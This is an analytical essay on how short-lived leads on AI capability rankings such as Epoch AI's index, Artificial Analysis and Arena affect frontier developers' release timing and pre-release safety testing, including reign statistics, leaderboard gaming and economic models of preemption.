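# How short-lived leads in AI rankings affect when developers release their models

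## What is a "best model" title, and how is a release date chosen?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell access to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Several outside organisations rank these models, and the model in first place on a widely followed ranking is loosely called the "best model". That title changes hands often. In spring 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described an industry whose leaders change every few months and whose business customers avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

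Many people conclude from this turnover that developers lose out by delaying a release. Leads are short, so a finished model has only a limited number of days on which it could be the best available. Those days are valuable because customers, journalists and investors look to whoever is on top, and a developer that spends extra weeks on testing gives up some of them.

The opposing argument is that a model that does harm, or has to be recalled, can lose its developer more trust and revenue than a few weeks in first place would earn. The developer can also regain first place with its next model, but customers whose data it has leaked may never return.

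The group of developers at the frontier also changes. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, counted six developers with a model above 50 on its main index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI, Z AI and Meta. For most of the time since late 2022, one or two developers had been at the frontier at once. Google was not among the six, but by late November it had the top three models on a different ranking.

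### How the rankings work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers, or bugs in real software that a model has to fix. Models improve until they get nearly every task right, and the scores then no longer distinguish good models from very good ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. People who compile rankings therefore either combine many benchmarks or use none.

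Epoch AI pools them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes its statistics from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. The calculation estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark, all together, so that the predicted scores fit the real ones as well as possible:

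score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C, its ECI, equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's scoring method affects which model holds the title and when. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and new data can slightly shift the scores of older models. Some results come from developers, who may report only the flattering ones, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind, a competitor in the ranking, funded the paper behind the method, though Epoch AI has full rights over the index. The gap between the top models can also be smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. In Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 (plausible range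 about 152 to 158), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed with 152 (about 149 to 157). Google held the title, but the ranges overlapped too much to show which model was better.

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company replaces tests as they become too easy for models. This changes the scores, so only those from the same version are comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 60 in July 2026 but 50 in September, after Artificial Analysis had introduced new tests.

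The score also depends on how much computation a model uses before it answers, which users can often choose. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists that OpenAI model at 43 on the lowest setting and 57 on the highest. Headline comparisons use the 57, although customers who don't change the setting get the version that scores 52.

Arena, a website, ranks models by preference vote. A visitor asks a question, sees two answers without the models' names, and picks the better one. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes fitting these votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. The ratings use the chess scale, on which a model that leads another by g points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)) of their contests. The gap between first and second place in late November 2026 was seven points, which means the leader should win about 51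 of every 100 contests. Votes measure which answers people like, and these may not be the correct ones. Some developers have also gamed the rankings by testing several undisclosed variants on Arena and letting only the best score appear.

A developer can also claim first place using its own launch table, the set of results it publishes with a new model. This is the quickest way to claim the title and the least reliable, because the developer picks the benchmarks, the settings and the rivals. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show whether another company's model does better.

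Honest rankings can put different models first depending on how they weight benchmarks. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI by 166 to 164, but Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two equally on its index, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task.

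A reign is the number of days that a model, or a developer, holds first place on a given ranking. A new model can end another model's reign without ending the developer's if both models come from the same company. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly account of Arena by the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon entered in first place in the week of November 9 to 15, 2026, with 1,526 points, just above Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1,522. The starting date of a reign also varies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Arena added it to its web development board on September 5, its agent board on September 8 and its main text board on September 11, eight days after release, which is a long delay when leads last only weeks.

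### Who held the titles in November 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and suggests the model for overnight work more than for conversation.

The "best" model is best only relative to other models, and it can still fall short of what a buyer needs. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the ECI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

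Arena's text board ranked the models quite differently. On November 22, it had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth with 1,502, behind three older Anthropic models (Arena, 2026). The board drew on more than nine million votes across 427 models. By the formula above, voters would still prefer Fable 5.2 to Carbon about 46 times in 100.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx, a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports this result but calls the model bad at software engineering. So in late November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each truthfully advertise a best model. This slightly weakens the argument for releasing quickly, since a developer that loses one title may still hold another.

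### From the end of training to general release

General release means making a model available to any paying customer or member of the public. The work before release is mostly out of public view, but GPT-6 Astra's dates give a sense of how long it takes. The model's training data run to April 30, 2026, and OpenAI released it on September 3. Some of the training must have happened after April 30, so the steps between the end of training and release took about four months at most.

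The longest phase of training produces a model that is good at continuing text. Further training, on example conversations and on tasks that a computer can grade, teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Research managers decide when to stop, and they can nearly always stop sooner, because training has no fixed end point and the model improves more slowly as it goes on. Whatever they leave out can go into the next version. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and followed it with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2 by November.

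Internal use usually starts before this work is over. Employees try the model in their own jobs and find faults that nobody thought to test for. Because this happens alongside the other steps, it need not delay the release. It also lets the company benefit from the model before any customer has it, which weakens the idea that an unreleased model earns nothing.

Safety evaluation is testing a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran an automated assessment for conduct such as deceiving users or going along with misuse. It found low levels, similar to those of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, and published the details in the model's system card, a technical document that accompanies a launch. A developer can shorten this step by automating tests, starting on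 an unfinished version of the model, or testing less. Testing less weakens the evaluation. The other two need not, though results from an unfinished version may not hold for the final one. If a test finds a serious problem, the developer cannot plan in advance how long the repair will take.

Outside groups and selected customers test models before release. Epoch AI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. The developer generally decides who gets access and for how long, so it can easily shorten this testing, and the testers can do little except say publicly that they had too little time. The *Epoch AI* page also describes a private version of the ECI that Anthropic runs with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores don't match the public ones exactly, but they should give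 Anthropic a fair idea of where a model will rank before anyone outside the company knows.

Staged access means giving a model to selected partners before, or instead of, general release. Anthropic used it in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards. It limited Mythos 5, which it said had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model, to a restricted group and planned to widen access through a "trusted access program". The safeguards affected the rankings because some requests to Fable 5 that are flagged as risky are redirected to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch. Independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because it was not on public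 sale. A developer that uses only staged access may therefore have the most capable model in the world without holding the "best model" title.

Before launch, the developer also needs enough computing power to serve its customers, and rushing helps least here because executives sign contracts for chips and data centres long in advance. New models can also need a lot of computing power. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens (fragments of words) in the Artificial Analysis tests, about five times as many as GPT-6 Astra. A developer short of hardware can still launch on time if it limits demand through high prices, usage caps or a default setting that uses less computing power. It then holds first place with a model it cannot sell to everyone who wants it. In that case, a few more weeks of testing may reduce sales only slightly, because the chip shortage would have limited them anyway.

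Senior management sets the launch date. Under the safety policies in force in 2025, OpenAI's leadership decided after an internal advisory group made a recommendation, while at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided. At both companies, the people responsible for revenue had a large say in whether the testing was sufficient. Safety staff could argue for more time, and a government could sometimes press for it, but the company normally decided for itself whether to delay a launch by a few weeks.

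A model may become unavailable even after its general release. On June 16, 2026, a week after the launch of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index by four points but described it as "currently unavailable". The best model customers could use was Opus 4.8. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, so anyone measuring how long it held the title has to decide whether to count the days when it led the ranking but was unavailable.

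## How long does a model stay at the top?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a new leader typically keeps first place for about seven weeks, according to a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. The analysis covers every leader since OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders since then, none of which had led for 100 days. OpenAI's o1 came closest with 98 days, followed by o1-mini (96), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84), GPT-5 (61) and o3-pro (58).

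A developer typically leads for about eleven weeks before a competitor overtakes it. That is longer than the seven weeks a single model typically leads, because about half the time the new top model came from the same company as the old one. Most of OpenAI's leads have lasted around six months or longer.

### How Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI counts a model as the leader if it scores higher than every model released before it. Its reign runs from its release date to the release date of the next model that outscores it. Any increase in the estimated score, however small, counts as a change of leader.

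The analysis also uses current scores to rank past models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the December 2025 scores, but by June 2026, after new data and a refit, it trailed 153.43 to 153.75. The 2026 analysis therefore ends Google's lead after 23 days, on December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and the slightly stronger GPT-5.2 Pro.

Going by release dates and the June scores, 16 models took the lead after GPT-4. The last, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, was still leading, so there were 15 finished reigns, covering 784 days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, came just behind it, with 161.00 to 161.29. Epoch AI's September list puts Fable 5 ahead, with 162.48 to 161.71, which makes it the 17th leader and ends GPT-5.5 Pro's reign after 47 days. The news site ProPakistani had already reported in June that Fable 5 was first, the first Anthropic model there since Claude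 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier.

With Fable 5 included, the 16 finished reigns after GPT-4's cover 831 days. Their mean length is 52 days and their median is 48, both about seven weeks.

Leads became much shorter in early 2024 but have not shortened steadily since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the analysis, suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and that competition has become much fiercer since. The three leaders after GPT-4 lasted 40, 34 and 38 days, the next three lasted 84, 96 and 98, and the nine after Gemini 2.5 Pro's brief lead in spring 2025 averaged 47. Fable 5 then seems to have led from June 9 until the launches at the start of September 2026, roughly 85 days, which would be the longest lead since o1's.

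### Reigns by developer

OpenAI kept the lead when o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024. The periods below therefore combine consecutive leaders from the same company. The order of the models comes from the September list, and the dates come from Epoch AI's original analysis.

| Developer | Leading models | Period in first place | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Mar 14, 2023 to Feb 29, 2024 | 352 |
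| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Feb 29 to Apr 9, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | Apr 9 to Jun 20, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 20 to Sep 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | Sep 12, 2024 to Mar 25, 2025 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25 to Apr 16, 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | Apr 16 to Nov 18, 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18 to Dec 11, 2025 | 23 |
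| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | Dec 11, 2025 to Jun 9, 2026 | 180 |

Without GPT-4, the mean is 104 days and the median is 78. The mean is double that for individual models, but neither figure describes any of the three companies very well. OpenAI held first place on 662 of the 831 days (80%). Google DeepMind led twice, for just over three weeks each time. Seven weeks at the top would therefore have been too long an estimate for Google and far too short for OpenAI.

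A company can stay in first place by releasing a series of models that each lead only briefly. A rough check on whether OpenAI did this is to measure how long each leading model went before another company released one with a higher score. On the September scores, o3 stayed ahead of every competitor for 216 days, until Gemini 3 Pro appeared. OpenAI would have kept first place through that summer without releasing o3-pro or GPT-5, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points in July. Similarly, o1-mini would have led for 130 days, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Across all 16 leading models, the median time before a competitor released a higher-scoring model was 90 days.

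This check assumes that competitors would have released the same models on the same dates whatever OpenAI did, which may not be true. It is also sensitive to small revisions in the scores. GPT-5.2 Pro stayed ahead of other companies' models for 126 days on the September scores but only 56 on the June ones, because Claude Opus 4.6 is just below it in the September set and just above it in the June set. Still, a single strong model seems to keep its developer ahead for about three months rather than seven weeks.

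### How thin the leads are

GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.32 points in the June scores, and their plausible ranges (151.2 to 160.3 and 150.9 to 160.4, respectively) were almost identical. GPT-5.2 Pro led Gemini by 1.3 points, but their ranges also overlapped.

Small leads are normal. In the September list, the median gap between a new leader and the one it replaced is about two points. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. At that rate, two points is about seven weeks of progress. It is also roughly the distance from a typical score to the edge of its 90% range.

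In only two of the 17 changes of leader did the new model's range lie entirely above the old one's score or range. These were o1-mini's win over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1's over o1-mini. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which anchor the scale, have no ranges.)

Epoch AI says that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several reigns "moderately". A strict version of that rule, in which a model takes first place only when the bottom of its 90% range is above the top of the current leader's, would lengthen them a lot. GPT-4 would stay first for 548 days, until o1-mini replaced it. The next five completed reigns would last 96, 120, 113, 103 and 107 days. OpenAI would hold first place without a break from March 2023 to November 2025, and Anthropic would never hold it.

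This rule is too strict, since one model can be clearly better than another even when their ranges overlap a little. The true figure is probably between seven and fifteen weeks. A lead that nobody can measure reliably can still matter commercially, because journalists and advertisers report which model is first and rarely mention the uncertainty.

### Is overtaking random or regular?

A developer planning a launch would like to know how long leads last on average and whether it can predict when the next one will end.

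If a model's chance of losing first place were the same every day, however long it had led, there would be many short leads and a few very long ones. The median lead would be about 69% as long as the mean (the exact factor is ln 2). With a mean of 52 days, half of all leaders would lose first place within about 36 days.

The actual median is 48 days, or 92% of the mean. It is also the best estimate of the title's half-life, the time by which a new leader has an even chance of having lost the top spot. If overtaking were random, about five of the 16 reigns would have ended in their first three weeks, but none did. Seven ended between day 22 and day 42, and six of the remaining nine ended by day 61.

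Could this be luck? If 16 purely random reigns add up to 831 days, the probability that even the shortest lasts at least 22 days is

(1 − 16 × 22 / 831)^15

which is about 1 in 4,000. The result depends heavily on the shortest reign, that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's September list dates this model to March 31, 2025, six days later than the original analysis. That shortens its reign to 16 days and raises the probability to about 1 in 250, which is still low.

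Same-day launches are a bigger problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026, and both beat the previous leader on the June scores. The count above gives the whole reign to GPT-5.3 Codex. Adding a zero-day reign for Opus 4.6 would make the calculation about the shortest reign useless, but it would affect the comparison of median and mean less. With that reign added to the June figures, the mean is 49 days and the median is about 46, or roughly 94% of the mean, which is still well above 69%.

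Part of the regularity comes from how companies schedule releases. In eight of the 16 cases OpenAI replaced its own model, and a company rarely follows one flagship with a better one a week later. The lengths of the eight developer reigns look much more random. Their median is 75% of their mean, close to the 69% that random overtaking would produce, though eight reigns are too few to support a conclusion. A developer that sees a five-week-old model in first place can reasonably expect a new top model soon but has little idea which company will release it.

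### Reigns on Arena

Models appear to stay in first place for a shorter time on Arena. Smith, writing for the website AIGazine, reports an Arena analysis of every leading model since mid-2023. By that account, the average leader now holds first place for about 35 days, drops out of the top five within five months and leaves the top ten after about seven. By the time of the article, o1 had fallen to 56th place and Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

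The 35-day figure is an average, so it is best compared with the ECI's mean of 52 days. Smith doesn't list how long each model led or explain how the leads were counted, so the article is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's dated list. For example, readers can't tell whether the average covers the whole period, including GPT-4's long lead, or only recent models.

It is also unclear how the analysis treats ties, which can greatly change the answer on Arena. In October 2025, LMArena (now Arena) showed four models in joint first place on its text leaderboard: Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,451 points, two Claude models with 1,446 and 1,445, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 1,441. Google would be the only leader if just the highest score counted, but counting joint leaders would put three companies in first place at once, and reigns would be longer and overlap.

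GPT-5 was in the second group on that Arena board, with 1,437 points, while OpenAI led the ECI with GPT-5 and then GPT-5 Pro. GPT-4.5 ranked above GPT-5 on Arena, although it was eight months old and scored 12 points lower on the ECI. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led the ECI for 22 days, until April, yet a version of it was at the top of Arena half a year later.

The two rankings differed again the following spring. Arena's *March 2026* (2026), a monthly update, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 models stayed at the top of the text leaderboard while GPT-5.4 High entered in sixth place. On Epoch AI's September scores, Opus 4.6 never led, and GPT-5.4 Pro took first place on March 5. The Arena update also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 dropped out of Arena's top ten about four months after its release, faster than the seven months in Smith's account.

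### Private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how far private testing had distorted Arena's ratings. They examined two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that Arena let only a few companies test versions privately and hold back the weaker scores. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. The version on the public ranking was not necessarily the one customers could use.

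Picking the best of many scores gives an inflated result even when the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 identical versions of a model, and chance typically moves each rating about five points up or down. The luckiest version will on average be rated about ten points too high, which is more than the seven-point gap between first and second place in late November 2026. Luck could therefore decide which model ranks first, at least until new votes correct the rating.

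Large companies also saw more of the questions that Arena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company can therefore climb the ranking by learning what Arena's visitors like to ask, without making its model much better at anything else.

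The paper also reports that Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 models, though its official list named only 47. Arena ranks two models partly by their results against other models. These indirect comparisons become less reliable when Arena retires models while the mix of questions is changing.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and began the study after it thought one of them had appeared in too few contests. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, though this has little effect on the counts of versions and votes.

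Arena disputed the paper, saying that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases and that the paper's simulations wrongly treated all versions as equally good. The second point has some force, because if the versions differ in quality, picking the one with the highest score is partly picking the better model. Singh and colleagues' main proposal is that Arena permanently publish every private result, which would settle how much of the gain is luck. They also asked Arena to limit each company to something like three private versions at a time and to retire models openly and by the same rule for everyone.

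Anonymous testing before release continued. Arena's March 2026 update describes an unnamed image model that appeared on August 12, 2025, two weeks before its public release. It quickly became the most-voted model in the site's history and turned out to be Google's. Arena keeps a dated public log of the models that join its leaderboards, with entries through at least September 2026. The log shows when a model entered a ranking, but not how many private versions the company tried first.

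## Does a short lead make delay more costly?

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would take first place if released today, but its safety staff ask for another month. A competitor may release something better in that month, so waiting puts first place at risk. Whether the developer loses more by waiting when leads are shorter is a separate question, which the usual argument tends to leave out. The answer depends on how the developer benefits from being first.

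### How much of the title a wait loses

Assume that competitors overtake at random, at a rate of L per day. L is roughly the chance, on any one day, that somebody releases a model better than the finished one. The chance that nobody has done so after d days, so that the model still reaches first place, is

e^(−Ld)

The half-life of the title is then ln 2 / L. If the half-life is 49 days, which matches the seven-week median on the ECI, L is about 1.4% a day.

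If overtaking is random, a model released on day 90 that reaches first place should stay there as long, on average, as one released on day 1. Waiting therefore lowers the chance of reaching first place but not the expected time there, and the developer loses a share 1 − e^(−Ld) of the expected value of first place.

The opposite assumption is that one competitor has a fixed launch date, 49 days away. The developer can then be sure of first place until that date, but each day of waiting takes a day off its time in first place, so waiting d days loses d/49 of the value.

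| Length of wait | Loss with random overtaking, half-life 49 days | Loss with random overtaking, half-life 90 days | Loss if a competitor launches in exactly 49 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 18% | 10% | 29% |
| 30 days | 35% | 21% | 61% |
| 90 days | 72% | 50% | 100% |

The 90-day half-life is probably the most realistic because it is the median time before a different company released a better model, and a developer loses nothing to a competitor when it replaces its own model.

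All these figures assume that the model does not improve during the delay. A developer that keeps training may release a stronger model, which competitors will find harder to beat.

### Daily gains and one-time gains

Percentages leave out the total value of first place, which is smaller when leads are short. Suppose first place brings a gain of v per day, such as extra sales, only while the lead lasts. If overtaking is random, with a chance L each day, the average lead lasts 1/L days and is worth v/L in total. The first day of delay loses a share L of that total, which equals v. The loss is therefore one day's gain, whether leads last two weeks or two years.

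Longer waits cost less as leads shorten. If v is $1 million and the half-life is 49 days, the title is worth about $70.7 million, and a 30-day wait loses 35% of it, or $24.4 million. With a half-life of 14 days, the title is worth $20.2 million, and the same wait loses 77% of it but only $15.6 million. The loss is smaller because, when leads are short, a developer that launched at once would have spent fewer of those 30 days in first place.

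Now suppose that taking first place, however briefly, earns the developer a one-time gain of P, for example from customers who sign up because of the launch and stay after the lead is gone. Waiting a day carries a chance L of losing P altogether, so the first day of delay has an expected cost of LP, which does rise as leads shorten. If P is $50 million, the first day costs about $0.7 million at a half-life of 49 days and $2.5 million at 14 days. A 30-day wait costs $17.3 million at the longer half-life and $38.7 million at the shorter.

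A new model also earns money that has nothing to do with its rank, because some customers will pay for an improvement on the developer's old model even if a competitor sells something better still. Call this b per day. As long as nobody has overtaken the finished model, one more day of waiting costs

b + v + LP

Only the term with P depends on how long leads last. So the claim that short leads make delay expensive is a claim about the part of the prize that survives losing the title. (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a formal model of release timing, charge the developer a constant cost per week of delay and include no rival lab, which amounts to leaving that term out.)

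P may not be large in a market where leads are short. Axios described business customers who avoid long commitments so that they can switch models, and such customers may not stay. Their readiness to switch may well raise v, since more of them arrive when a developer takes the lead, but a high v makes delay costly whether the half-life is short or long.

When the gain is one-time, a competitor's fixed launch date gives the developer a deadline rather than a daily cost of delay. If the competitor will launch in exactly 49 days, the developer can test for 48 days without risking P, but it loses all of P if it waits longer.

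### When to stop testing

Testing lowers the expected harm from a release, which is the cost of each possible fault multiplied by the chance that it does damage. Write H(d) for the expected harm that remains after d days of testing, counting only what the developer itself would pay for. The developer should keep testing while the next day removes more expected harm than it costs, and release the model when

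−H′(d) = b + v + LP

The left side is the expected harm that one more day of testing removes. This rule slightly understates the case for waiting, because a developer that loses the title partway through testing gives up only b for each further day of delay.

For a worked example, suppose that testing finds the easy faults first, so that the remaining harm halves every 14 days. Then H(d) = H₀e^(−kd), with k = ln 2 / 14, and the best stopping point is

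d* = (1/k) × ln( kH₀ / (b + v + LP) )

Suppose H₀ is $200 million, v is still $1 million and P is still $50 million, ignoring b. The developer should then test for about five weeks if the half-life is 49 days, and about three weeks if it is 14 days. With no one-time gain, the developer should test for about six and a half weeks, whatever the half-life.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, commercial pressure changes the best testing period less than one might expect. Doubling the daily cost of waiting shortens that period by 14 days, and doubling H₀ lengthens it by 14 days. If a developer would pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes, the best testing period for its own interests is 28 days shorter. In the example with a 49-day half-life, testing falls from five weeks to about one. The share of the harm a developer pays for can therefore affect its testing time more than how long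 leads last.

Real testing is less smooth than this curve. A test either finds a serious fault or it doesn't, so a developer has to revise its estimate of H as results come in. One bad result can justify months of delay that seemed unnecessary before the test.

### When competitors choose their dates too

So far we have assumed that competitors launch at random times, whatever the developer does. In practice, companies watch each other and can change their launch dates, which can lead them to launch much earlier.

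In a simple example, two developers finish equally good models on the same day. Each needs 60 days to test properly, and every day it cuts from testing adds $1 million to its expected losses from faults. Launching first is worth $40 million more than launching second. If one developer plans to launch on day 60, the other does better by launching on day 59, because it gains $40 million and adds only $1 million to its expected losses. The first developer then prefers day 58, and the dates keep moving earlier until day 20. A developer that launches on day 20 adds $40 million to its expected losses to gain $40 million, so it does no better than a competitor that launches second after full testing.

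Economists call this preemption. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of preemption leaves two competing firms with equal profits. This result does not generally extend to markets with more than two firms, which limits its relevance here because three companies have led the ECI and others have come close. They also found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms can adopt late together.

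Short leads weaken the incentive to preempt rivals if the gain from being first builds up daily. Suppose the $40 million in the example comes from 40 days in first place at $1 million a day. If launches by other companies cut leads to 14 days, being first is worth only $14 million, and the first launch moves from day 20 to day 46. But if the gain is a one-time sum, short leads don't reduce it, and companies will still sacrifice testing to be first.

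Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small lead makes its competitors drop out, because they cannot expect to catch up. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. AI developers clearly can, since the lead has changed 17 times since GPT-4, so a developer that gets slightly ahead shouldn't expect the others to give up.

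Launching second also has advantages, because the company can see which faults users find in the first company's model, what regulators object to and what customers will pay. If these lessons are worth more than the top ranking, each company would like the other to go first, and the resulting waiting game pushes release dates later.

Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, found that the second firm to launch can earn more than the first, even if it learns nothing from it. In their model, each of two firms chooses one date to start selling a product that improves steadily for as long as the firm develops it. The outcome depends on when being first becomes more profitable than being second. If that happens before the date a leader would ideally choose, a firm launches early to preempt the other. If it happens later, one firm sells a basic product early and has the market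 to itself for a while, and the other launches a better product later and earns more in total.

In one version of the model, the patient outcome occurs when customers differ enough in how much they will pay for quality. AI customers seem to differ a lot. Some will leave a slow, expensive model such as Fable 5.2 to work overnight, while many would rather have a fast answer for a few cents. A developer with a slow, excellent model may therefore lose little when a competitor launches quickly. However, Dutta and colleagues let each firm launch only once. An AI developer can sell a basic model now and a better one in two months, so launching early is more attractive than it is in their model.

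### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of this problem in AI, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety precautions and does not include time. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s.

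A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is that it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives

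s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. A high μ makes teams safer, since skimping on precautions does little for a team when capability decides most of the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

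| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about each other's capabilities makes the outcome worse. When everybody's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. A team with a large lead can therefore be cautious, but a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions, because otherwise the runner-up could overtake it by taking fewer. This version of the model is the closest to the present situation, in which everyone's capability is published in rankings and the gaps at the top are small.

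Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. At μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The winner in this model wins permanently, whereas first place on a ranking changes hands every few weeks. A developer that loses first place can regain it with its next release, so e should be well below 1. With five teams and public capabilities, halving e cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. Short leads therefore have opposing effects in this model, because narrow gaps encourage risk but the chance of a quick comeback makes losing less serious.

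Critics have mostly criticized the set-up as too simple. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that each team chooses only once, so no team can respond when it sees a competitor slow down. A reader in a LessWrong discussion titled *ai arms race* objected that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. This objection is fair for ordinary reliability, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. It is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a product can have them and still work well.

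Armstrong and colleagues conceded much of this. They listed refinements they had left out, such as uncertain information and teams that dislike one another to different degrees. They presented the model as a source of insight, and its percentages are best read that way.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

In the stopping rule, a developer tests for longer when a failure would cost it more. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this does not hold for a disaster that affects every company. Suppose a competitor will launch anyway, and there is a probability p of a disaster that costs every company D, regardless of who launches. The company that launches first expects V − pD and the one that launches second expects S − pD. The difference is V − S, which does not depend on D. A bigger disaster therefore doesn't delay any launch, but it increases the range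 of situations in which companies launch at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

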